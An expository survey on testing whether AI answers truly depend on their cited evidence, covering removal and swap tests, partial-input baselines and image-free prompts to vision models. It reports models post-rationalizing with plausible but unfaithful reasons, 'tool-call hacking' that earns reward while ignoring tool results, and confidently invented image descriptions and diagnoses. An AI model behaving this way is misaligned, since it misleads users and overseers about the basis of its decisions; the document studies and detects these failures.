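# Detecting AI outputs that ignore the evidence they appear to rely on

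## What it means for an answer to use its evidence

Language models often present an answer with material that seems to support it, such as a cited document, a description of a photograph, a database result or reasoning written out before the conclusion. Readers assume the answer is based on that material. Sometimes the model instead produces the answer from memory, habit or a hint in the wording of the question, and would have given the same answer without the material. Researchers test for this mostly by removing or altering the material and checking whether the answer changes.

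Suppose a customer-service agent is a language model that can call software tools and act on what they return. A customer writes that a shop charged her twice and asks for one of the charges back. The agent looks up her account record, which shows two identical charges a minute apart. It approves the refund and says it decided "based on the account record". Someone then reruns the same conversation but changes the record to show a single charge. The agent approves the refund again and gives the same reason. The record was in the model's input both times, but the decision did not depend on it.

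This would not be detectable from the log of the first run. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) study agents that issue refunds and make similar changes. Their scoring program checks whether the agent had obtained every required fact, about the right charge, before it acted. This check catches an agent that issues a refund without looking up the facts, but it would pass the agent above, which did look them up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the log shows what information was available and what the agent did, but that this doesn't establish what the model relied on internally.

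This failure is called *bypass*, which means reaching an answer in a way that does not depend on the evidence the answer appears to rest on. Ignoring evidence counts as bypass only if the answer appears to rest on it. Had the agent written "we refund all claims under ten dollars", it would have made just as little use of the record, but it would not have misled anyone about that.

### Four kinds of evidence

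The simplest kind of evidence is text or an image supplied with the question, such as the passage in a reading test or a photograph. Even then, we need to specify which part counts as evidence. If the task is to count objects in a photograph, the photograph contains those objects but also a background from which a model could guess the usual number. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which proposes a training method for image-reading models, distinguishes sensitivity to the whole image from dependence on the region that supports the answer. If a model's answer changes when the whole picture is blurred, the model may be responding only to the loss of the background.

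In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the model's input. The model then answers from them, often with citations.

A tool result is whatever a search engine, database or program returns when the model calls it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes calculators, whose output usually is the answer, from search tools, whose results the model must read and draw inferences from. A calculator's contribution is therefore easy to see, whereas a model can run a search and then ignore the results. The paper uses the term "tool-call hacking" for cases where a model learns this behavior in training, earning high reward for well-formed calls and right answers while its reasoning does not causally depend on what the tools return.

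Written reasoning differs from the other kinds of evidence because the model produced it. It may be free text or a structured form, such as a grading rubric that the model fills in before it gives a mark. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Chain* that agreement between the reasoning and the answer does not show that the answer relies on the reasoning. The model could have taken a shortcut from the input to the answer and written reasoning that happens to agree with it.

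### Present, removed, replaced

A little notation helps. Write y = f(q, e), where q is the question along with everything else the tester holds fixed, e is the evidence, f is the whole system (the model, its instructions and its settings) and y is the answer. Three runs then matter:

- f(q, e), with the evidence present. This is the answer under suspicion.
- f(q, ∅), with the evidence removed.
- f(q, e′), with the evidence replaced by different evidence that implies a different answer.

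The model's answer in the second run is its *prior answer*. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), a study of models whose memory conflicts with the documents they are given, obtains it by asking the question with no outside evidence. The study discards replies of "Unknown" but keeps wrong answers, because they still show what the model remembers. A prior answer need not come from memory, though. The refund agent has no memory of this customer, but its prior answer is "approve", perhaps because most such requests in its training ended in approval or because the customer's own message describes a double charge.

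"Depends" has a fairly standard meaning here, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) defines an event E as causally dependent on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Similarly, an answer y depends on evidence e if f(q, e) gives y and the run with e removed, or changed, does not. A tester has to specify whether e is removed or changed, because the two tests can give different results. Suppose an agent replies "I cannot find your account" when the lookup returns nothing, and approves the refund whenever it returns any record. Removing the record changes the agent's answer, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that the agent uses the record. The tester would have to replace the record with a different one to see that its contents make no difference.

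Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, give the removal comparison an exact form for agents that search. They delete the retrieved passages from the model's context, hold the question, the search history and the reasoning already on the page fixed, and let the model answer again. In the notation above, with ν standing for a clean-up step that ignores capitals, articles, punctuation and spacing, their measure is

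s = 1 if ν(f(q, e)) ≠ ν(f(q, ∅)), and s = 0 otherwise.

The condition about reasoning matters because the model may have already copied the key fact from a passage into its reasoning. Deleting the passage then leaves the copy in place, so s can be 0 even when the answer depends entirely on the search.

A yes-or-no measure also misses cases where the evidence made the model's answer more likely without changing it. *Evidence-RL* captures these by measuring how much the log-probability of the given answer drops when the evidence is removed: log p(y | q, e) − log p(y | q, ∅), where y is the answer, q is the question and e is a region of the image. A value near zero means the answer is about as likely without that region.

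To test a model with replacement evidence e′, the tester needs to know what answer e′ implies. Somov and colleagues therefore choose tasks where a fixed rule C turns the evidence into the answer, for instance by adding up the items of a rubric. Each edit then has one correct answer, so the tester can check whether f(q, e′) = C(e′). This is stricter than checking whether the answer changed, because a model that responds to the edit with an unrelated score fails.

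Two problems affect all of these comparisons. A model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same input, so a tester needs a control run, which repeats the procedure without the change, to measure how much the answers vary anyway. A blanked-out record is also unusual in an input, so the answer may change because the record looks strange. Philosophers face a similar problem in explaining what it takes to hold a belief *for* a reason, rather than merely to have the reason. Paul Moser's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, requires that the reason causally sustain the belief "in a nondeviant manner". An answer that changes only because the input looks broken depends on the evidence in a deviant manner. Cheng and colleagues concede that their measure may include some of this effect.

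### Could, can and did

People often confuse three questions: whether any system could solve the task without e, whether this particular model can, and whether this answer depended on e.

The "could" question concerns a task or a dataset. The usual test is a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a procedure in which the tester removes the same part from every training and test example and trains a new model from scratch on what remains. If that model scores well, the task has a solution that its designers did not intend. If it scores badly, the result shows only that one model failed to find one sort of pattern in one part of the input, so it is hard to answer the question with a firm "no".

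The prior answer settles the "can" question for one model, case by case. Cheng and colleagues stress that the result depends on the model and can change with training. A question that needs a search today may not need one after another month of training.

The "did" question concerns a single output. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) offer a thought experiment about the gap between this question and the other two. A person learns a task from examples full of giveaways. She has to rely on the giveaways to get anything right if the context is removed, but she may well learn to do the task properly if she sees the full examples. Her ability to cheat is therefore only a reason to check whether she does.

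Variations on the refund agent show how the answers combine. "Solve" here means deciding correctly most of the time.

| Case | Could anything solve it without the record? | Can this agent? | Did this approval depend on the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all requests are valid; the agent approves everything | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearly all requests are valid; the agent approves by default but refuses when the record shows one charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
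| Honest customers tend to quote a transaction number; this agent never learned that cue and goes by the record | Yes | No | Yes |
| The requests give nothing away; the agent approves everything, often wrongly | No | No | No |

As in the last row, a model that cannot do the task without the evidence can still fail to use it and be wrong half the time. The only safe inference is that if a particular model can do the task without the evidence, then the task can be done without it.

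A correct answer doesn't show whether a model can use its evidence or whether it did. Cheng and colleagues observe that scoring only the final answer's correctness gives the same credit to an answer from memory, an answer from a document, and an answer from memory after a pointless search.

### Error, invention and unused citations

An answer that bypasses its evidence can still be correct, as the first refund was. Errors also occur without bypass, as when an agent wrongly refuses a request because it relied on an outdated record.

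A bypass also differs from hallucination, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes as generating plausible but incorrect or fabricated information. Hallucinated evidence does not exist. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) deals with agents that assert values their tools never returned. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-use failures, covers a related case, in which the answer opens with "Per" and a tool's name although the log contains no executed call. A careful reader can catch both by checking the log. That check does not reveal a bypass, because the record is real and the agent may quote it accurately.

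The hardest case to distinguish is a citation that is correct but unused. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed. The second process is *post-rationalization*, which means producing an answer first and then attaching a citation or reason that did not produce it. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues therefore define a citation as faithful only if the document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Checking support alone does not test for a causal effect, so tests of citation use have to alter the documents.

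A document can also influence a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads a passage or responds to it by contradicting it. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) measures how strongly each sentence's probability depends on the retrieved text, and cautions against treating that dependence as semantic support.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

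An output is *faithful* when what it says or implies about its basis agrees with what it in fact depended on. Usage varies, and Wallat and colleagues note that some earlier work on citations used the word to mean only that the cited source supports the claim. The most important distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's decision. The phrase "Based on the account record" is highly plausible because a good clerk would write it.

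Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be used to measure faithfulness. Judges cannot see the model's process, and if they understood it, they would not need the explanation. They can only report whether the explanation looks right to them, which measures plausibility. Using correct answers prepared in advance introduces a similar bias, because those answers reflect what the model ought to do. Explanations of wrong answers also need testing just as much as explanations of right ones.

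An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove each decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better choices with the system than without it, even though none of the highlights shows how the model reached its decision. In real use, Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

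They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so someone determined to find a counterexample will find one. It is more useful to ask for which tasks and inputs the explanation is faithful enough. An agent might rely on the record when an account looks unusual but approve routine accounts without using it. A single verdict on whether its stated reasons are faithful would hide this difference, which an overseer needs to know about.

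### When the answer does not change

Suppose a tester removes an account record that supported approving a refund, and the agent still approves it. This result is consistent with bypass but doesn't establish it, because the agent's prior answer was also to approve. When the record was available, the agent may have read it and found its first guess confirmed, or it may never have used it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) makes the same point about counting outcomes. It compares runs with tools against a reference without them, and when both are correct, the count can't show whether the tool helped or merely coincided with a correct answer.

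Testing whether an agent uses a record requires a record that disagrees with the agent's prior answer. If the agent still approves the refund when the record shows only a single charge, its approval did not depend on that difference in the record. If it refuses, the contents of the record can change its decision. Even then, it is unclear whether the original approval was based on the record, since the agent may approve by default and check the record only for grounds to refuse. Whether the record "produced" the approval in that case is partly a question of definition. The distinction probably matters little to someone overseeing refunds, because a record showing a single charge would have stopped the payment.

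The replacement also has to cover every copy of the fact, because evidence can be *redundant*, meaning that two or more sources are each enough to support the answer. If the customer has also attached a bank statement showing the same two charges, removing only one source doesn't change the answer. Mueller uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time would miss the effect of both.

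## Partial-input baselines: solving a text task without the evidence

Before testing whether a model used its evidence, it helps to know whether the task can be solved without it. If customers' messages alone reveal which refunds are valid, an agent can learn to approve the right ones without learning to read account records. A partial-input baseline checks a whole dataset for such giveaways. Feng and colleagues break the procedure into four steps: choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced examples.

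A partial-input model's score means little by itself, so testers compare it with the score from always giving the most common answer and with the score of the same kind of model trained on the full input.

This test differs from deleting the passage and rerunning a finished model because it trains a new model on questions alone. A model trained with passages may do badly without them just because the input is unfamiliar, a mismatch between training and test inputs that researchers call *distribution shift*. The new model avoids this problem because it is trained and tested on the same kind of input. However, the result describes the dataset and the new model, not the model people plan to use.

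### Guessing the label from one sentence

The best-known results come from natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. The premise is the evidence, so a model that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than chance.

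These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 pairs. Its makers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of neighboring words, labeled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, while always picking the most common label gets 34.3%. On two test sets from MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, while always picking the most common label gets about 35%.

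The classifier could predict the labels from the workers' writing habits. Many workers wrote false hypotheses by using a negation such as "nobody" or "no", or by describing people sleeping. They wrote true ones by making the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or an exact number to "at least". They wrote ones that might be true by adding a purpose or a reason, and those hypotheses were longer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose examples also change dogs to animals and add a purpose, catching a stick. Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, so the classifier's score comes from many small habits.

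These are old results from weak classifiers, but a stronger model scores only slightly higher. Feng and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt to a task by further training. It reached 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. The problem remains when a language model writes the examples. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples GPT-4 generated. GPT-4's examples apparently contain some of the same patterns as the workers' examples, perhaps more consistently.

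### Reading comprehension without the reading

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this kind of test on datasets where a model answers questions about a passage. They trained some models with the right question and a scrambled or random passage, and others with the right passage and a random question. Substituting text, where other researchers delete it, let them leave the design of each model unchanged. These are some of their results, in percent:

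| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's books, missing prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What (news) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (news) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (encyclopedia-style passages) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The question-only column shows how well a model does without the passage. A high passage-only score points to a different fault, in which the passage reveals the answer regardless of the question.

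The children's-book test gives a model 20 sentences from a story and asks it to fill in a word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a preposition, a model that wasn't shown those 20 sentences did slightly better than one that was, presumably because the grammar of a sentence often determines which preposition fits. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of puzzles generated from templates, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for one given the full input.

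The CNN dataset was much harder to solve from partial input. It replaces the names in each article with anonymous markers, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect this is why, since a model can't then use what it has learned about particular people to guess the answer. Who-did-What leaves the names in.

The low SQuAD score is harder to interpret because part of the drop to 4.0 comes from the answer format and doesn't measure how much careful reading the questions need. SQuAD answers are copied from the passage, so a model without the passage has nothing to copy from. In place of the passage, Kaushik and Lipton gave the model random words with the answers to all the relevant questions scattered among them.

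Current models can answer many reading questions without the passage, even though nobody has trained them to. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the passages from RACE, a four-option reading test built from school exams. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.4% without them and 96.3% with them. On QuALITY, which uses much longer articles, they found that 49.7% of the questions were answered correctly without the article by at least two of three models. If all three had guessed, that figure would have been 15.6%.

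These are prior answers from finished models, so memory could explain some of them, as could cues in the wording. RACE came out in 2017, so later models may have trained on it. Eltahir and colleagues dropped the QuALITY questions that their models could answer without the article. A smaller model not used in the selection still scored 33% on the remaining questions without the article, where chance is 25%. Filtering with one group of models removed most of the problem, but probably not all of it.

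### How much the evidence adds, in bits

Accuracy is hard to compare across tasks because chance accuracy may be 50% on one and 10% on another. It also doesn't reflect how confident the model was. An information-theoretic measure handles both problems. It starts from the loss on one example, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The loss is 0 bits if p is 1, 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 2 bits if p is 1/4.

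Let V be a family of models, such as every model that one can get by training BERT further. Write H_V(y | q) for the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach when it predicts the answer y from the question q, and H_V(y | q, e) for the lowest it can reach when it also has the evidence e. The *usable information* that the evidence adds is

I_V(e → y | q) = H_V(y | q) − H_V(y | q, e).

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the basic measure, which compares an input with no input. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended it to measure what an input adds beyond a baseline, here q. To estimate what e adds to q, a tester trains one model on q and another on q and e, measures the average loss of each on fresh examples, and subtracts the second loss from the first.

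Suppose the three inference labels are equally common. A model with no input does best by giving each label a probability of 1/3, for a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Suppose a model that sees only the hypothesis always gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit, and a model that sees both sentences always gives it 0.8, for a loss of 0.32 bits. The hypothesis then reduces the loss by 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits, and adding the premise reduces it by another 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits. Someone who looked only at the full model might attribute the whole 1.26-bit reduction to the premise.

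*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) found that in SNLI, the hypothesis alone gave BERT between 0.55 and 0.59 bits of usable information, depending on the label. The premise and hypothesis together gave it between 1.06 and 1.31 bits. The premise, which is the evidence, therefore adds between 0.51 and 0.72 bits, so nearly half of the information BERT can use in SNLI is available without it.

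The result depends on V because information can be present without being usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in the classical theory carries as much information as the plain text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing. Similarly, a premise that adds 0.6 bits for BERT may add more for a model that understands it better.

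Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a version for single examples. Applied to the evidence, it is

log₂ g′(y | q, e) − log₂ g(y | q),

where g is the model trained on the question, g′ is the model trained on the question and the evidence, and y is the correct answer. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

| Probability of the correct answer from q | From q and e | Information added by e |
|---|---|---|
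| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 3 bits |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | −1 bit |

In the first case, the question alone was almost enough to answer correctly. In the second, the evidence was essential. In the third, the evidence made the labeled answer less likely, either because the model misread the evidence or because the label is wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabeled examples among those with the lowest scores in their data.

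This resembles the drop in log-probability that *Evidence-RL* measures, except that it compares two separately trained models and scores the correct answer, regardless of which answer the model gave. A value of 3 bits means that the evidence helped predict the correct answer to that question, but it doesn't show whether some other model used the evidence.

### A low score does not rule out giveaways

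In the same BERT measurements, the premise alone provided almost no information (between −0.02 and 0.03 bits), but it added more than half a bit when the model also had the hypothesis. Information can lie in the combination of two parts without being in either part alone. A partial-input baseline will miss any giveaway that appears only in the combination.

Feng and colleagues built a dataset to demonstrate this. They added a code word to every premise (A, C or E) and to every hypothesis (B, D or F), and chose the pairs so that together they determine the label:

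| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so all three labels remain equally likely for a model that reads A in the premise but doesn't see the hypothesis. The same holds for a model that reads only the hypothesis. In an extreme version of the dataset, containing only the nine combinations in the table, both partial-input baselines score at chance, but a model with the full input can score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

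This example also shows a weakness of usable information, which counts any pattern in the evidence that helps to predict the answer, even a meaningless one. Each code word alone provides 0 bits, but the two together provide 1.58, the most that three equally common labels allow. The calculation would therefore attribute 1.58 bits to the premise beyond what the hypothesis provides, although all of them come from the code word in the premise.

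Real datasets contain milder cases. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. Earlier work would have called the 29.9% of examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong "hard", but the extra word solved about 15% of them. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the noun is "camera" and the correct label is contradiction. The most similar training examples included captions of children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which a child cries.

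Feng and colleagues count "camera" as a giveaway because the word looks useless to a human reader. One could object that it is part of the real evidence, and that a person might make the same guess about a photo. Either way, the full-input model can use a pattern that the hypothesis-only test can't detect.

SWAG was an attempt to build partial-input testing into a multiple-choice dataset. Its wrong answers were selected to fool a group of classifiers, some of which had only part of the input. BERT then solved the dataset easily from the full input. Feng and colleagues take this to show that the method can produce questions just hard enough to defeat the classifiers used in the selection.

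A low score can also mean that the examples are too hard for the model even with the full input. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses intended to fool strong models, over three rounds. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 42.6% on the second round after training on this dataset's hypotheses alone, and 43.3% after training on both sentences. The hypothesis-only score is low compared with SNLI, but adding the premise raised it by only 0.7 points. Without the full-input score, the low hypothesis-only score could be mistaken for evidence that the model relies on the premise.

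### A high score does not show that a model ignores its evidence

Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much full-input models depend on the giveaways. They split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their classifier had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabeled. Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 94% on the easy examples but 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the giveaways.

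The results can also be interpreted more favorably. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard example wrong by definition, so models that labeled about 70% of them correctly must have used something it missed, whether the premise or subtler cues in the hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this more directly by replacing the evidence, a method called a *swap test*. They picked examples that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, because these were likely to contain strong giveaways. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that another label became correct. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the rewritten premise, she sits on the ox in the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

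One author did the rewriting. The other labeled the new pairs without seeing the original or intended label. The two agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This gave 300 examples from SNLI, 50 for each of the six possible label changes.

Another 300 came from a related task in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes the hypothesis that he is eating less likely. Here the researchers kept the third sentence, rewrote the hypothesis and reversed the correct answer.

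They then tested RoBERTa models that had trained on ordinary, unedited examples with the full input. On the ordinary SNLI test set this model scored 91%, against 70% for its hypothesis-only counterpart. On the related task the scores were 82% and 65%. A model that went by the hypothesis alone would mostly repeat the old label on the edited SNLI examples and be wrong. The full-input model's accuracy on them was as follows:

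| Correct label before the edit | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

On the related task, accuracy was 0.76 when the edit turned a weakening sentence into a strengthening one and 0.75 in the other direction. To check that their edits hadn't introduced obvious new cues, the researchers ran word-counting models on the full edited input. The models scored only 16% on the SNLI half and 24.3% on the other half.

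The exception is the accuracy of 0.42 (21 of 50) on neutral examples that became entailments. The sample is small, but the gap from the other cells is too wide to be chance. This may be because neutral hypotheses tend to contain added detail, which the model could be treating as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirms it. An average over the six cells, about 0.73, would not show this low score.

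Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score is a reason to check a model but doesn't prove that the model ignores the context. Their result shows that the premise can usually override the giveaway when the two disagree. As with the refund agent, it doesn't show what the original answers depended on, because the premise and the giveaway agreed in the original examples.

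### Answering from the options alone

In several studies, researchers gave large language models only the options from a multiple-choice test, without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four models on three datasets. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than a baseline that always picks the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The study found no evidence that memorization alone explained these scores.

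In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 newer models only the answer options, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and dataset when the models had only the options, and in 25 of 36 when they also had the question.

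Prompting a model without further training can understate how much the answer options reveal. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, compared with 23% when they only prompted it.

On a revised version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, the trained model reached 83%. It reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, and 87% on HellaSwag itself. By contrast, models that are only prompted do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when given the options alone. Chandak and colleagues treat the trained model's scores as lower bounds, since a different classifier might score higher.

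They argue that multiple-choice tests measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easier than producing a right answer. Balepur and his coauthors accept that the options leak information but argue that using it isn't always a trick.

Suppose a model sees only the answer options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and use what it knows to answer that question. The 2025 study found both strategies in a sample of 180 written reasoning traces. On ARC, when a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it then chose the correct answer and 9% of the cases where it chose a wrong one.

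The reasoning in these traces may not have produced the answers. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence" and ran three checks on them. First, most models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Second, another model could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time, which shows only that the trace and the answer agree. Third, when questions were altered, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. This is stronger evidence, but the check covered only 42 questions.

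*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether models that answer correctly from the options alone have inferred the question or used a shortcut. Three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. The check reports a shortcut only if their majority answer is correct and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but the check classed only 6% as shortcuts. Removing the shortcut questions from 12 benchmarks didn't change the ranking of ten models.

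However, the 6% may be too low a measure of giveaways. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that seems to infer a missing question may partly remember it.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A model that reconstructs the question and answers it correctly may be good enough for a test of knowledge about recycling. But when the purpose is to check whether answers rest on the supplied material, reconstructing the question is no better than relying on a crude cue, because the model hasn't used the material in either case. The same problem arises when an agent correctly infers what an account record probably contains without reading it.

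An options-only score also doesn't show how a model answers when it has the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions from commonsense datasets on which models do well from the options alone. They chose the questions to expose models that over-rely on the options. None of the 12 models showed such reliance when given both the question and the options. They conclude that skill at exploiting options doesn't by itself explain high leaderboard rankings. This conclusion is about overall scores, so a model may still have ignored the question in individual answers.

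## Removing the image from vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Their answers often read as descriptions of an image, so one way to test whether they rely on the image is to ask the same question without it. Researchers first did this with small models built for a single dataset. When they tried it on general-purpose models, many described the missing image in detail.

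### Question-only models and masked medical images

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, ran a partial-input baseline on VQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs. A model trained on the questions alone scored 48.2%, compared with 60.4% for the best model that also had the photographs. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they tended to ask about things that were there. For questions that start with "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was correct for 87% of them.

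To counter this, the researchers showed workers each question with 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one that changed the answer. A model that ignores the photograph gives the same answer for both the original and the new one, so it gets at least one wrong. The best model with images, trained on the old data, scored 54.2% on the new data, about six points lower than on the old. Workers could not find a suitable photograph for 22% of the questions.

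In a medical image, the evidence is usually one region, which a tester can blank out while keeping the rest. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, covered skin lesions with a black box that hid about 70% of a typical image and retrained a classifier on the masked images. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random malignant case above a random harmless one. The AUC stayed above 67%, the score of 157 dermatologists on other images with the lesions visible. A control run with completely black images gave 50%, which is chance.

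The classifier must therefore have used something outside the lesion, such as ruler marks or ink on the skin. The box may also have helped, because it had to be bigger for the largest lesions and so could reveal their size.

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) blacked out the center of chest X-rays, hiding most of the lungs. A network could still tell which of four collections an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92 for every pair of collections. Most studies at the time took all their COVID-19 images from one collection, so a network could seem to diagnose the disease by recognizing the source. When the comparison images came from a collection absent from training, the AUC for picking out the COVID-19 images was only 0.36 to 0.68. *Mask of truth* (2024) later used similar masks to hide the lungs in chest X-rays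 and the optic disc in eye images.

### Detailed answers about missing images

Current models can answer questions about an image without seeing it, even with no retraining. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but are sent with no image attached. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including medical scans, license plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. They use the term *mirage effect* for cases where a model describes an image it never received and expresses no doubt.

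GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. It averaged over 60% across the categories for models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

The responses were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed cell structures as proof.

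Many of the invented medical findings were serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with prompts that claimed an image was attached when none was. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and the most common diagnoses included melanoma and a kind of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Models were more likely to detect the missing image in chat apps than through the programming interfaces used for the tests, but stating in the prompt that there was an attachment removed most of that difference, so a failed upload could lead to a confident diagnosis.

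The mirage rate may be too high, because the judge only looks for doubt and doesn't check that a response describes anything. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared a judge of this kind with human labels in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, and the humans agreed with only about half of the mirages it flagged. The error on Phantom-0 could be smaller, because their test also included wrong images, and this judge can count an accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage.

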